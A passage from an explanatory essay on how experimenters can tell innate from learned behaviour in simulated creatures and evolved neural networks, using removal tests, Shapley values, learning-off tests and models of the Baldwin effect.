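Philosophers call such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of factors that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. The boredom link is insufficient because ball play also requires a ball and a reward. It is a necessary part of one combination that leads to ball play, but that combination is unnecessary because another, with random choices in place of the link, also works. *Lost in translation*, which discusses causation in the brain, treats this as normal in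 complex systems, where many factors jointly produce each outcome.

The earlier invented results for four groups of creatures are incomplete for this reason. Ball play appeared in 48 of 50 creatures with seeds and 45 of 50 without, so the seeds seem to add only 6 percentage points. But no group had its seeds intact and its learning switched off. If 40 of 50 such creatures also played, either the seeds or learning alone would be nearly enough to produce play. Ordinary creatures might then owe much of their play to the seeds, even though removing the seeds makes little difference.

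### After loss

If the behaviour disappears and the agents are otherwise healthy, the behaviour depended on something the experimenter removed. What was removed may only have made learning possible, so the loss doesn't show that the behaviour is innate.

In *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (Williams, 2006), tribes of animats, or simulated animals, compete to stack numbered bricks on a tower in the right order. Each animat has one neural network for choosing actions and another for choosing signals to the rest of its tribe. Both networks start with random weights, and the animat learns from the rewards it gets for placing bricks correctly. The networks' outputs serve as probabilities, so an animat sometimes tries an action it doesn't currently favour.

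Williams replaced this lottery with a rule that always picked the strongest output. The altered tribes lost all nine of their matches against ordinary tribes, and averaged 48 of the 1,000 points divided between the two sides. According to Williams, the rule suppressed the variety of behaviour that the task requires. The lottery doesn't favour brick stacking over other behaviour, but without it the animats try too few things to find out what works. The losses are therefore not evidence that stacking is innate or that the lottery contains the instinct for it.

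The mistake is easier to make when the ingredient is connected with the behaviour. Suppose newborn creatures have a built-in tendency to look at moving objects. Without it, a creature might never notice the ball and so never learn to hit it. The experimenter can test this explanation by supplying the experience the tendency normally provides, for example by repeatedly rolling the ball through the creature's line of sight. If the creature then starts hitting the ball, it needed the tendency only to see the ball.

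### The probability of a hidden seed

Simple arithmetic shows how far a result should change the experimenter's mind. Let m be the probability that the inventory missed the decisive seed, which might be an inherited network fragment that nobody had labelled. Let b be the probability that the behaviour passes the test by accident after its decisive seed has gone. A seeded behaviour survives if the inventory missed the seed, or if the experimenter removed the seed and the behaviour passed by accident:

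probability that a seeded behaviour survives = m + (1 − m)b

Suppose that, before the test, the experimenter considers it equally likely that the behaviour is seeded or learned. Suppose also that b is 0.05 and that a learned behaviour has a 0.9 chance of surviving. (It isn't certain to survive, because the removal may damage something that learning needs.) If m is 0.3, a seeded behaviour survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a surviving behaviour is seeded after all is:

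0.335 ÷ (0.335 + 0.9) ≈ 0.27

The answer depends heavily on the quality of the inventory.

| Probability that the inventory missed the decisive seed (m) | Probability that a seeded behaviour survives | Probability that a surviving behaviour is seeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.0975 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% |

The value of m is probably high for the ball-playing creatures in the browser game, because the developer published no inventory and some seeds seem to have stayed in. If m is 0.8, survival is almost no evidence against a seed, since it lowers the probability of one only from 50 to 47 per cent.

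Testing more creatures doesn't solve this problem. A larger sample can bring b close to zero, but m stays the same because any missed seed is in every creature. At m = 0.3, ruling out accidents lowers the final probability only from 27 to 25 per cent. Having someone else search the code would help more. If that person also had a 30 per cent chance of missing the seed, and the two searches were independent, m would fall to 0.09 and the final probability to about 13 per cent. The searches won't be fully independent, though, since a seed that one person overlooks is often hard for anyone to spot.

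The same reasoning applies to a loss. With m = 0.3, a seeded behaviour disappears with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and a learned one with probability 0.1, so a behaviour that disappears has an 87 per cent chance of having been seeded. This figure assumes that removing the seeds rarely interferes with learning. If a cruder removal stopped half of all learned behaviours, the figure would drop to 57 per cent.

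The formula treats "seeded" and "learned" as alternatives, although many behaviours are a mixture. It also requires a single result for the whole test, such as whether the group met a success rate the experimenter set in advance. The probabilities are guesses, but writing them down shows which one matters most.

### Seeds that can replace each other

Even with a good inventory of seeds, removing them one at a time can mislead, as it would have in the Avida experiment. Suppose a creature has two seeds for ball play, a link from boredom to striking and a link from the sight of a toy to striking, and either one is enough. Removing either link alone changes nothing, but removing both stops ball play.

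Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, point out that when two elements can each compensate for the other's loss, removing them one at a time leads to the false conclusion that both are superfluous. They measured how common this problem is in a computer model of yeast metabolism, where a "knockout" means disabling a gene. Single knockouts missed at least a third of the genes that contributed significantly to growth. However, the genes they found accounted for about 95 per cent of the total contribution, so the missed genes together contributed little.

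Redundant parts needn't resemble each other. Macia and Solé (2008), in *Distributed robustness in cellular networks*, studied digital circuits that had evolved to withstand the loss of a component. They attribute the robustness of evolved systems largely to degeneracy, where parts with different structures do the same job. An experimenter who looks only for duplicate instincts could therefore miss, for example, a foot whose shape does the same job as an instinct.

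When several parts can replace each other, we need a way to divide the credit among them. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when its turn comes. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, define it for removal experiments. If v(S) is the agent's performance with only the parts in S intact, and there are n parts, then:

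Shapley value of part i = (1 ÷ n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i)]

In the example, performance is 1 if the creature plays and 0 if it doesn't. There are only two possible orders.

| Order of adding the seeds | Contribution of the boredom link | Contribution of the toy link |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom link, then toy link | 1 | 0 |
| Toy link, then boredom link | 0 | 1 |
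| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

Removing one link at a time would have given both links a score of zero. The Shapley values add up to 1, the full difference between a creature with both links and one with neither. A part that never makes a difference gets zero, and interchangeable parts get equal shares.

But the Shapley value doesn't show how the parts work together. If ball play required both links, each link would contribute 0 when added first and 1 when added last, so the values would again be one half. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter can calculate an interaction term, which is the joint contribution of the two links minus what each contributes when the other is missing. This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if either link is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if the creature needs both.

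Learning can also be treated as one of the parts. In the invented results, 96 per cent of creatures played with both seeds and learning, 90 per cent with learning alone and 8 per cent with neither. Suppose 80 per cent would play with seeds alone. The seeds then add 72 percentage points when they come first and 6 when they come after learning. Their Shapley value is the average, 39 points, and learning's is 49. If only 8 per cent would play with seeds alone, the values are 3 points for the seeds and 85 for learning. Removing the seeds produces the same 6-point drop in both cases, so the drop can't show how much they contributed in ordinary creatures.

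### Removing parts from evolved controllers

Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues developed the use of Shapley values for removal experiments, and *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* sets out the method. They soon applied it to artificial agents with evolved neural networks. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006) studied agents that searched a grid for food and avoided poison. To eat, an agent had to stand still on the food for an exact number of steps, from one to six depending on the experiment, so it needed some way of counting.

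Each network had ten neurons besides its sensors, and Saggie-Wexler and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of intact and disabled neurons. They disabled a neuron by making it fire randomly at its usual average rate, so the rest of the network still received a normal amount of input. The longer an agent had to wait, the more evenly the contributions were spread across its neurons. An experimenter who finds a single "counting neuron" in an agent that waits one step therefore shouldn't expect to find one in an agent that waits six steps.

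Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. These networks also had 100 connections among their neurons, which gives about 10^30 combinations, so the researchers estimated the connections' contributions from a small sample of combinations. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) develops such estimation methods and applies them to food-seeking agents with up to 100 elements.

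In a removal test, each combination of seeds requires a new set of agents raised from birth. With ten candidate seeds and 50 agents per combination, a full analysis would require raising 51,200 agents, so it makes sense to remove all the seeds together first. If the behaviour survives, the agents didn't need any of the listed seeds, and the experimenter needs to calculate Shapley values only if they want to know what the seeds did in ordinary agents.

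Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found that removing a single part can also exaggerate its importance. They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a typical human. They then disabled its neurons and connections, first one at a time and then in many combinations, without letting the network learn in between.

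When Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled neuron 0 together with all 11 of its connections, the score hardly changed. But cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other. Neuron 0 stood for taking no action. One of the network's inputs kept exciting it, and the loop suppressed it. Without the loop, neuron 0 overrode the neurons for moving and shooting, so the player stood still and got shot. When they cut the input as well as the loop, the network played properly again.

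A removal test can mislead when the removed link only held back a competing behaviour. For example, if the experimenter removes a link that stops bored creatures from resting, they may rest all day and never touch a ball, even though the link did not directly produce ball play. The experimenter should therefore check what the creatures do instead of playing, and see whether suppressing that behaviour brings ball play back.

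The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron, whereas single removals suggested that it hardly mattered. Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the single-removal ranking as biased. That ranking does miss the conflict between the loop and the input, but it is correct about the intact network, which could do without neuron 0. The Shapley value averages over many badly damaged networks, in some of which neuron 0 is much more important. It is good for finding interactions but less useful for deciding whether a normal agent needs a particular part.

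### Teaching and random exploration

Different kinds of experience can also replace each other, as Williams found with the brick-stacking animats. An animat lives for 200,000 simulated seconds, after which the program replaces it with a newborn that has random networks. The newborn inherits nothing genetically, but it can learn from older animats, which can command younger ones to perform particular actions, such as fetching a certain brick. If obeying leads to a reward, the younger animat learns to repeat the action. It also signals its success, and animats within range learn to give the same command in similar circumstances.

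Williams tested whether this teaching improved a tribe's performance and at first found that it made little difference, because every newborn went through a random phase of trying out actions before it began to follow its networks. Tribes that explored in this way but couldn't teach did nearly as well as tribes that could. Williams gives no figures for this comparison.

Teaching became clearly useful only after Williams restricted the random phase to the first generation. Later newborns tended to get stuck in mediocre habits if they had no teachers, but continued to do well if they did. Tribes whose elders could command younger animats won 19 of 20 matches against tribes with no authority. The gap was much smaller when each tribe was alone in the world. Tribes with elders in command then took an average of 294,000 seconds to score 200 points, compared with 327,000 for tribes without authority.

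After only the early trials, Williams could reasonably have said that the animats didn't need teaching, but would have been wrong to say that teaching had no effect on what they learned. The later solo trials show that tribes could stack bricks without any commands, though more slowly. So brick stacking didn't depend on teaching, but teaching substituted for exploration and gave an advantage in competition.

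Animats also explored unusually freely in the random phase, ignoring both the penalties for losing fights and the rewards for placing bricks. Williams notes that a real organism can't ignore the consequences of its actions. By the standard used to sort candidate seeds, the phase is a general condition, because it doesn't favour brick stacking over other actions. But an experimenter who leaves such a phase in should report it, since a behaviour that survives with this kind of exploration might disappear if mistakes were harmful.

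Williams's signals show a similar pattern. In most trials, each tribe had a random selection of about half the possible signals. Few signals made much difference on their own, apart from the commands to return to the tower and to drop a brick. But when two tribes with the same age-based authority competed, the tribe with more signals tended to score higher. The correlation was weak (0.24), but it suggests that the tribes could make up for losing one signal more easily than for losing several.

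### Behaviours with a known seed

Before relying on a behaviour's survival as evidence, the experimenter should run a positive control to check that the procedure can abolish a behaviour that really is seeded. The experimenter removes a known seed in the same way as the others and raises new agents. If the seeded behaviour still appears, the procedure can't detect seeds, at least not of that kind, and the survival of ball play means very little.

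The ideal control is a behaviour that the creature has no way of learning. Eating when hungry is a poor control. Newborns in the browser game have an instinct for it, but food also brings a reward, so creatures might learn to eat without the instinct, as some instinctless norns did. Food sharing is no better, because the developer's two accounts disagree about what produces it.

An experimenter can check a removal test on a deliberately planted behaviour. For example, a colleague could add a link that makes creatures turn in a circle whenever they see a blue object, with no reward for doing so. The experimenter then has to find the link, remove it and confirm that the circling stops. If the circling continues, the experimenter may have missed the link or removed it ineffectively, for instance by silencing a gene after it had already shaped the brain.

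Planted seeds can also be used to estimate m. Suppose a colleague hides 20 seeds of various kinds and the experimenter finds 18. The observed miss rate is 10 per cent, but with so few seeds the Wilson interval runs from about 3 to 30 per cent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the probability that a surviving behaviour is seeded would then be between 8 and 27 per cent. This range may be too low, because a deliberately planted seed is probably easier to find than one that nobody recognised as a seed.

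Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, used the same idea to test methods of analysis. They designed a network of ten neurons, including some that could replace each other, so they knew in advance which ones mattered. Removing neurons one at a time failed to detect the importance of three of them. Measuring which neurons were active when the network performed well assigned high importance to a neuron that had no effect on performance.

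Their own method, a forerunner of the Shapley analysis, learned from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of removals and identified all the neurons that mattered. It also predicted the effects of combinations it hadn't been trained on, with a correlation of 0.998 between predicted and actual performance. They then tried it on three evolved agents they had already studied in other ways. In all three, as they expected, it gave a high score to a "command neuron" that switches the agent between modes of behaviour. This was a less demanding check than the designed network, where they had built in the right answer.

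### One behaviour at a time

A positive control shows that the procedure works for one kind of seed, but the result for ball play doesn't extend to other behaviours. Deutscher and colleagues found large differences between tasks even within the same yeast cell. Besides overall growth, they examined the production of 41 substances the cell needs. For some of these, single knockouts revealed only 20 per cent of the contributing genes, and the genes they revealed made about 40 per cent of the total contribution.

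Growth had looked simpler because it requires all the substances at once. A gene that is essential for any one of them is therefore essential for growth, and such genes get most of the credit. A broad measure such as lifespan could hide the sources of a creature's behaviours in the same way. Removing an instinct to flee might shorten the creatures' lives considerably without showing where ball play comes from.

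The same part can even help with one behaviour and hinder another. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which biologists had used a laser to destroy neurons in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and tested how well it moved towards four different chemicals. They looked at eight pairs of sensory neurons. One pair, called ASE, was the most important for all four chemicals, but the contributions of the others varied from chemical to chemical. A pair called ASH had a negative contribution, so on average the worms found their way better without it. ASH isn't a useless part, since other experiments indicate that it helps worms avoid toxic substances. (The biologists had tested only 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and Kaufman and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the rest.)

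No single removal test can show that a creature has no instincts, or that every behaviour that survives the test was learned. The inventory for ball play, for example, lists what favours hitting a ball over rolling it, and may omit a seed for some other behaviour.

### Putting a seed back

After removing all the seeds, the experimenter can restore them one at a time in newly raised agents. If the behaviour disappeared because the agents needed a particular seed, restoring that seed along with whatever else they needed should bring the behaviour back. If the behaviour does not return after every seed is restored, the removal procedure probably damaged something else.

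Restoring seeds also distinguishes cases that removal alone cannot. If an agent has two candidate seeds, A and B, and can't learn the behaviour without them, there are four simple possibilities.

| How the seeds work | Remove A only | Remove B only | Remove both | Remove both, then restore A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Lost | Survives | Lost | Returns |
| Only B matters | Survives | Lost | Lost | Stays lost |
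| Either is enough | Survives | Survives | Lost | Returns |
| Both are necessary | Lost | Lost | Lost | Stays lost |

An experimenter who only ever removed both seeds would get the same result in every row.

Restoring a seed is useful even when the behaviour survived without it, because the seed may still speed up discovery. If creatures discover ball play sooner with the boredom link restored, the experimenter can check whether that particular link is responsible by giving another group an equally strong link from boredom to an unrelated action. If that group also discovers ball play sooner, the extra link may be making bored creatures more active.

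The return of a behaviour doesn't prove that the seed produces it directly. When Amaikokonut switched the navigation instincts back on, the norns could navigate again. The instincts may have guided each journey, or they may have led the norns to make a few successful journeys from which they learned to navigate. To find out, one would have to restore the instincts in norns that can't learn.

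## Switching learning off: newborn behaviour and evolved behaviour

Testing a creature like Socrates, the *Creatures 2* norn that couldn't learn, is the reverse of a removal test. The experimenter keeps the seeds, disables learning and looks at what the agent still does. Any behaviour that remains is innate in the sense used here, because the agent can't have learned it.

*Peeking inside the mind of a norn* reports that Socrates unexpectedly led players to realise that the learning feature in *Creatures 2* was broken, and that they went on to develop the Canny Norns and other breeds. The post doesn't explain how she revealed the fault. She may have managed about as well as other norns, which would have been odd if the others were learning from experience. If so, instincts produced much of the behaviour that players had attributed to learning.

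Instincts and learning can each be on or off, which gives four kinds of norn.

| Instincts | Learning | Example | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Ordinary norn | Starts with useful habits and can change them |
| On | Off | Socrates | Rigid and predictable |
| Off | On | Amaikokonut's instinctless norns | Naive and chaotic, and likely to die young without help |
| Off | Off | None reported | Would act at random or on command |

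### The learning contribution

A simple measure of what learning adds is:

learning contribution = performance after learning − performance at birth

If a newborn forager succeeds on 30 per cent of its attempts and the same forager later succeeds on 75 per cent, learning has contributed 45 percentage points. The figure can be negative, because a norn rewarded at the wrong moment may pick up a bad habit and do worse than when it hatched.

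Performance at birth is a misleading baseline for agents that mature. Some genes in Creatures switch on at puberty, and a growing body may move better without any practice. The experimenter can avoid this problem by raising two identical groups, one with learning disabled throughout, and comparing them at the same age.

How much learning contributes also depends on which seeds are present. In the earlier invented figures for ball play, 80 per cent of creatures play on seeds alone. Learning adds 16 points for creatures with the seeds (96 − 80) and 82 points for creatures without them (90 − 8).

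Disabling learning is easy when an agent learns in only one way. The creatures that Wu and colleagues studied correct each estimated value by a fifth of the error, so setting that fraction to zero would stop them learning. Learning is harder to disable in the ball-playing creatures in the browser game, because experience changes them in several places, including the familiarity score for each kind of object. If the experimenter freezes this score at its newborn level, a ball always counts as new, and curiosity may keep drawing the creature back to it for life. The creature might then hit the ball more often than an ordinary one, and the experimenter could mistake this side effect for a strong instinct.

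Norns in *Creatures 3* acquire their instincts by dreaming, so freezing all connections in the brain before hatching would disable the instincts along with learning. Freezing the connections at hatching would still block the instincts acquired in adulthood. To keep all the instincts, the experimenter would have to let dreams change the brain but stop waking experience from changing it.

### Inherited goals and learned actions

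Evolution makes the test harder to interpret, because a population that can learn may evolve differently from one that can't. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was the only feedback, with no reward signal written by a designer. Each agent inherited an action network, which chose what to do, and an evaluation network, which rated the agent's situation. The agent learned by adjusting its action network so that actions followed by better ratings became more likely.

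An agent of this kind can inherit a goal without inheriting a way to achieve it. Suppose its evaluation network gives high ratings to being near plants, while its action network initially produces random movements. Whenever the agent happens to step towards a plant, its rating rises and that step becomes more likely. The agent soon walks to plants reliably, although it did not do so at birth. Its offspring inherit the evaluation network but have to learn to walk to plants themselves.

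The inherited goal may also be bad. An agent that rates danger as good will learn to approach it, and would have been safer with learning switched off. Only selection can correct this, by removing the genes of agents that learn the wrong things. Batali and Grundy's argument that learning needs at least one innate evaluation applies here too, and in these agents the evaluation network provides that evaluation.

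Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. This is good evidence that the combination helps a population survive, but it doesn't show how much an individual from the combined population could do at birth. The population that evolved without learning doesn't show this either, because its members could succeed only through innate behaviour, so selection acted on that behaviour in every generation. Agents whose parents and grandparents all learned may never have faced such strong selection on their behaviour at birth.

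"Switching learning off" can mean two different experiments. One removes learning from the entire evolutionary history, which shows what evolution can achieve without it. The other disables learning only in newborns from a population that evolved with it, to show how much those agents rely on learning.

When agents have separate genes for goals and actions, researchers can also distinguish learned from innate behaviour without testing newborns, by comparing how fast the genes change over generations. A useful gene changes more slowly than one with no effect, because many of its mutations reduce the number of offspring. If the genes for liking plants hardly change while the genes for walking towards them change as fast as useless genes, selection must be acting mainly on the goal, and each generation is probably learning to walk towards plants. If the action genes later change more slowly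 than the goal genes, the walking has probably become innate.

This method does not distinguish a conserved action gene that specifies the finished behaviour from one that only supplies a clumsy first attempt from which the agent can learn. Disabling learning in a few newborns would separate the two cases.

### How learned behaviour can become innate

A behaviour that every generation learns can become innate even though no offspring inherit what their parents learned. This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct* divides it into two steps. First, a mutation spreads because individuals that can learn make good use of it. Second, because learning takes time and energy and sometimes involves dangerous mistakes, a rigid mechanism may later evolve to replace it. The result looks like Lamarckian inheritance, in which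 offspring inherit traits their parents acquired, but experience never alters the genes.

Genetic assimilation, an idea from the biologist Conrad Waddington, is the corresponding process in development. At first, a characteristic develops only in response to the environment. Selection then favours genes that make it develop more easily, until it appears regardless of the environment.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the first step with a deliberately extreme model. Each creature has 20 possible connections in its brain. Only one arrangement is useful, and an arrangement with 19 correct connections is no more useful than one with none. Each connection has its own gene, with three forms. A 1 puts the connection in, a 0 leaves it out, and a question mark installs a switch that the creature can set during its life.

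Learning in this model is pure guesswork. The creature tries random switch settings, up to 1,000 times, and keeps them if it hits on the right arrangement. Finding it early brings more offspring:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (trials left ÷ 1,000)

A creature with even one wrong fixed gene can never succeed, so its fitness stays at 1. If all of a creature's fixed genes are right, its expected fitness depends on how many switches it has. The table lists these values, calculated from the formula.

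| Switches left to learning | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | Nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 1 | 2 | Nearly 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 19.98 |

Without learning, only the last row would exist. Evolution would have to find one genotype among about a million, with no sign that it was getting close. With learning, a creature with ten correct genes and ten switches does much better than one with five correct genes and fifteen switches. As Houghton (2024) puts it in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning gives value to a partial set of the right genes that would otherwise be useless.

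Suppose the population starts with 1,000 creatures, and half of all genes are switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. The chance that a creature has no wrong gene is 0.75^20, or about 1 in 315, so roughly three creatures in the first generation could succeed. They typically have about 13 switches, which gives each of them about one chance in nine of finding the arrangement. Eventually one does, and its genes begin to spread.

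Hinton and Nowlan's simulated populations solved the problem after producing far fewer than a million creatures, whereas evolution without learning never solved it. Mating was part of the reason, because a creature born with the perfect arrangement would probably mate with one that had very different genes, and their offspring would lose the arrangement. With learning, offspring that inherited only part of it could still discover the rest, so a good creature had more than one good descendant on average.

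The second step did not go nearly as far. According to the table, replacing the last switch with the correct gene raises fitness from 19.96 to 19.98, an advantage of about 0.1 per cent. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that selection put very little pressure on the last few connections, because a creature with only a few switches needs only a few guesses.

A learning-off test on such a population can make a nearly complete instinct look absent, because the behaviour is all-or-nothing. A newborn with 17 correct genes and three switches in random positions has a one in eight chance of having the right arrangement at birth, and is almost certain to have it after learning. By this measure, learning contributes 87.5 percentage points, even though evolution has settled 17 of the 20 connections. If the experimenter counted correct connections instead, the newborn would score 18.5 out of 20 on average and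 learning would add only 1.5.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that Hinton and Nowlan had shown only that selection easily favours the ability to learn. This is a fair criticism if the Baldwin effect means that the behaviour itself becomes innate, since the creatures kept some of their switches. Fontanari and Santos also estimated how likely a learned behaviour is to become innate in the same model and how long this takes, and showed that the full effect can occur.

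In theory, learned behaviour may take a long time to become innate. According to Morgan (2020), the ability to adapt during life speeds up the appearance of useful traits, but theoretical work suggests that it slows their genetic fixation. Once individuals can reliably acquire a trait, they gain little more from being born with it. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* reports a related trade-off, in which genetic evolution is fastest with an intermediate amount of learning and slow with none or too much. If learning brings every agent to the same level of performance, selection can't favour those with better genes.

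Hinton and Nowlan point out that their creatures must be able to recognise the right arrangement, because they stop guessing when they find it. This ability has to exist before learning can guide evolution. They also suggest that some behaviours that are now genetically specified may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to achieve. In Ackley and Littman's terms, the evaluation network would come before the innate action.

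### Programs that came to depend on learning

*Relocating Nonlinearity* recorded innate and learned performance in every generation to test whether evolution takes over what learning supplies. These are the measurements that matter here, and the paper made them for 63 combinations of problem and learning method. But it evolved computer programs, which have no bodies and no world to live in, so its results apply to creatures only by analogy.

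Many of the study's problems involve parity. A program receives eight inputs, each of which is −1 or +1, and the correct answer is the product of the first few. With four relevant inputs, for example, the answer is +1 if an even number of them are −1. The program calculates a number from the inputs, and this unaided output is its innate behaviour. A separate learning method works out how to turn that number into an answer. This learner starts afresh for every program, and nothing it learns passes to the next generation.

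To solve the four-input problem alone, a program has to multiply the four inputs together. A program with a capable learner could add them instead, which is easier. The learner then only has to memorise the correct answer for each of the five possible totals: +1 for −4, −1 for −2, +1 for 0, −1 for 2 and +1 for 4. Without the learner, the sign of the total matches the correct answer for only 5 of the 10 input combinations where the total isn't zero, which is no better than guessing.

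The study ran 30 populations of 100 programs for each combination, over 100 generations. On the four-input problem, one of the learners was a random forest, a method that combines many simple decision rules. In the first generation, the best program scored 71.3 per cent on average both with and without this learner, so learning contributed nothing. By the last generation, performance with the learner had risen to 100 per cent and innate performance had fallen to 39.4 per cent, so learning contributed about 61 points.

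The gap between innate and learned performance widened in 44 of the 63 combinations. Innate performance caught up in four, but three of those had no learner, so their innate and final performance were the same by definition. Evolution therefore brought innate performance up to the learned level in only one of the 54 combinations with a learner.

The following table gives the percentage of runs in which the best program did not need learning. The column for evolution alone comes from populations that never had a learner.

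| Relevant inputs | Evolution alone | Linear learner | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |

The two-input problem shows why it matters whether the experimenter removes learning before or after evolution. Every population that evolved without a learner solved the problem, but only 4 of the 30 populations that evolved with a random forest produced a program that could solve it without the forest. An experimenter who tested only programs from those 30 populations, with learning switched off, might have wrongly concluded that evolution couldn't solve the problem.

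*Relocating Nonlinearity* attributes the widening gap to shielding. If the learner can correct a program's output, selection no longer favours programs whose output is already correct. But a more powerful learner doesn't always shield more. A linear learner can only scale and shift a program's output, yet on the easiest problems it left even fewer self-sufficient programs than the random forest did. With a linear learner, a program that outputs three times the right answer is as fit as one that outputs the right answer, so selection doesn't favour the correct program.

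After these results, it isn't safe to assume that a long-evolved behaviour has become innate. But in this study a program lost no fitness by needing a learner. In Hinton and Nowlan's model every extra trial reduced fitness, and instinctless norns often starved before they had learned to eat. The study cites Giles Mayley's earlier argument that learned behaviour becomes innate only when the fitness lost to learning outweighs the shielding. A creature's eating should therefore become innate sooner than its ball play, since it can survive while it's still learning to play.

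The falling innate score also doesn't mean the programs inherited less of value, since adding up the right four inputs and ignoring the other four is a large part of the solution. A newborn agent may similarly inherit a great deal that shows only when it starts to learn, which a learning-off test can't detect.

### Newborns with inherited layers

One way to detect it is to test newborns first and then see how fast they learn. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) did both in *Genes in Intelligent Agents*, using simulated walkers that had to cross obstacles to reach a finishing line. A six-layer neural network controlled each walker. In every generation, 50 walkers learned through reinforcement learning, and the winners of small tournaments passed on some of their trained layers, called learngenes. Each newborn's other layers started with random weights. Over 100 generations, passing on the last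 two layers worked best.

The researchers then put newborns on the course and kept their weights fixed as they moved. A newborn with random layers made large, aimless movements. One with the inherited layers moved slowly towards the finishing line, and its penalty for excessive movement was 7 per cent of the random newborn's. The low penalty is weak evidence of skill, since an agent that hardly moved would also have one. But the newborn with inherited layers also took a straighter path and covered more distance, which is better evidence that it had inherited something useful.

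The inherited layers also helped the walkers learn. On the four kinds of obstacle their ancestors had met, they reached the same rewards at least 100 training episodes sooner than walkers that started from scratch. They also learned faster on four unfamiliar kinds. On one of these, a course with dunes, they earned more at birth than the walkers that started from scratch did in their entire lives. The learning contribution alone would be misleading for that course, because agents that start well have less room to improve.

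Feng and colleagues describe this as the first observation of instincts in machines. That can't be right if instincts include the kind of built-in behaviour norns had in the 1990s. Inheritance in their agents is also Lamarckian, because the layers pass what an ancestor learned directly to its descendants. The behaviour is still innate in the newborn. A learning-off test can show that a newborn didn't learn to head for the finishing line, but not whether its ancestors did.

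### Learning with fixed weights

Keeping the weights fixed, as Feng and colleagues did, doesn't stop some kinds of network from learning. A recurrent network feeds its units' activity back into itself at the next step, so it can store information about the past in that activity.

A single unit is enough to show how this works. Suppose its activity at each step is:

new activity = 0.8 × old activity + 0.2 × reward

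The two weights, 0.8 and 0.2, never change, but the equation is equivalent to the learning rule of Wu and colleagues' creatures. A unit that starts at zero and receives the rewards for harvesting will therefore hold the same value as a creature's table would. If the unit's activity makes harvesting more likely, the agent learns to harvest even with its weights frozen.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained larger networks that can learn in this way. An outer training process adjusts the weights over many simulated lives, much as evolution would, but it calculates improvements instead of relying on mutations. Within each life the weights stay fixed, so the network can store what it learns only in its activity. It receives its own last action, the last reward and a signal of how much time has passed.

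The activity of an agent's network shows whether the agent is learning. In a task with two levers, a network that learned settled into one of two patterns of activity, depending on which lever was better. A network that didn't learn settled into the same pattern and chose the same lever regardless of which was better.

To switch off this kind of learning, an experimenter could return the activity to its newborn state before every decision. That would also erase ordinary short-term memory, such as which way the agent was heading, so the agent might fail for that reason. Replacing the reward input with a constant is less drastic, but the agent may still infer its success from its other senses. A safer check is to make two copies of the same newborn, give them different histories and then put them in identical situations. If they consistently act differently, experience has changed something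 in them, wherever they store it.

A change in behaviour with age isn't enough to show learning. These networks receive a time signal, so a network could switch from the first lever to the second at a fixed age, whatever rewards it got. The copies would then behave alike at every age despite their different histories.

### When it is better not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler built their networks to find out when an agent should learn at all. One of the two levers always gives a reward of zero. The other lever's average reward is fixed within a life, but each life's average is drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, so this lever is usually the worse choice. The width of the curve represents how much the world varies from one life to the next. Individual rewards also vary around the lever's average, and the more they vary, the longer it takes to learn whether the lever is any good.

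The best strategy is to try the uncertain lever a certain number of times and then stick with whichever lever seems better. If n is the number of trial pulls, T the length of life in pulls and μ the uncertain lever's average payment, the expected total is:

−n + average of [(T − n) × μ × probability of judging the lever good]

The first term is what the agent loses by exploring, an average of one unit per trial pull. The second is the benefit, which the agent can collect over the rest of its life. An agent that never explores gets zero.

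If individual payments don't vary, one pull reveals everything, and the formula gives the shortest life in which that pull is worth making.

| Width of the bell curve (standard deviation) | Chance that the uncertain lever is better | Shortest life in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 4 pulls |

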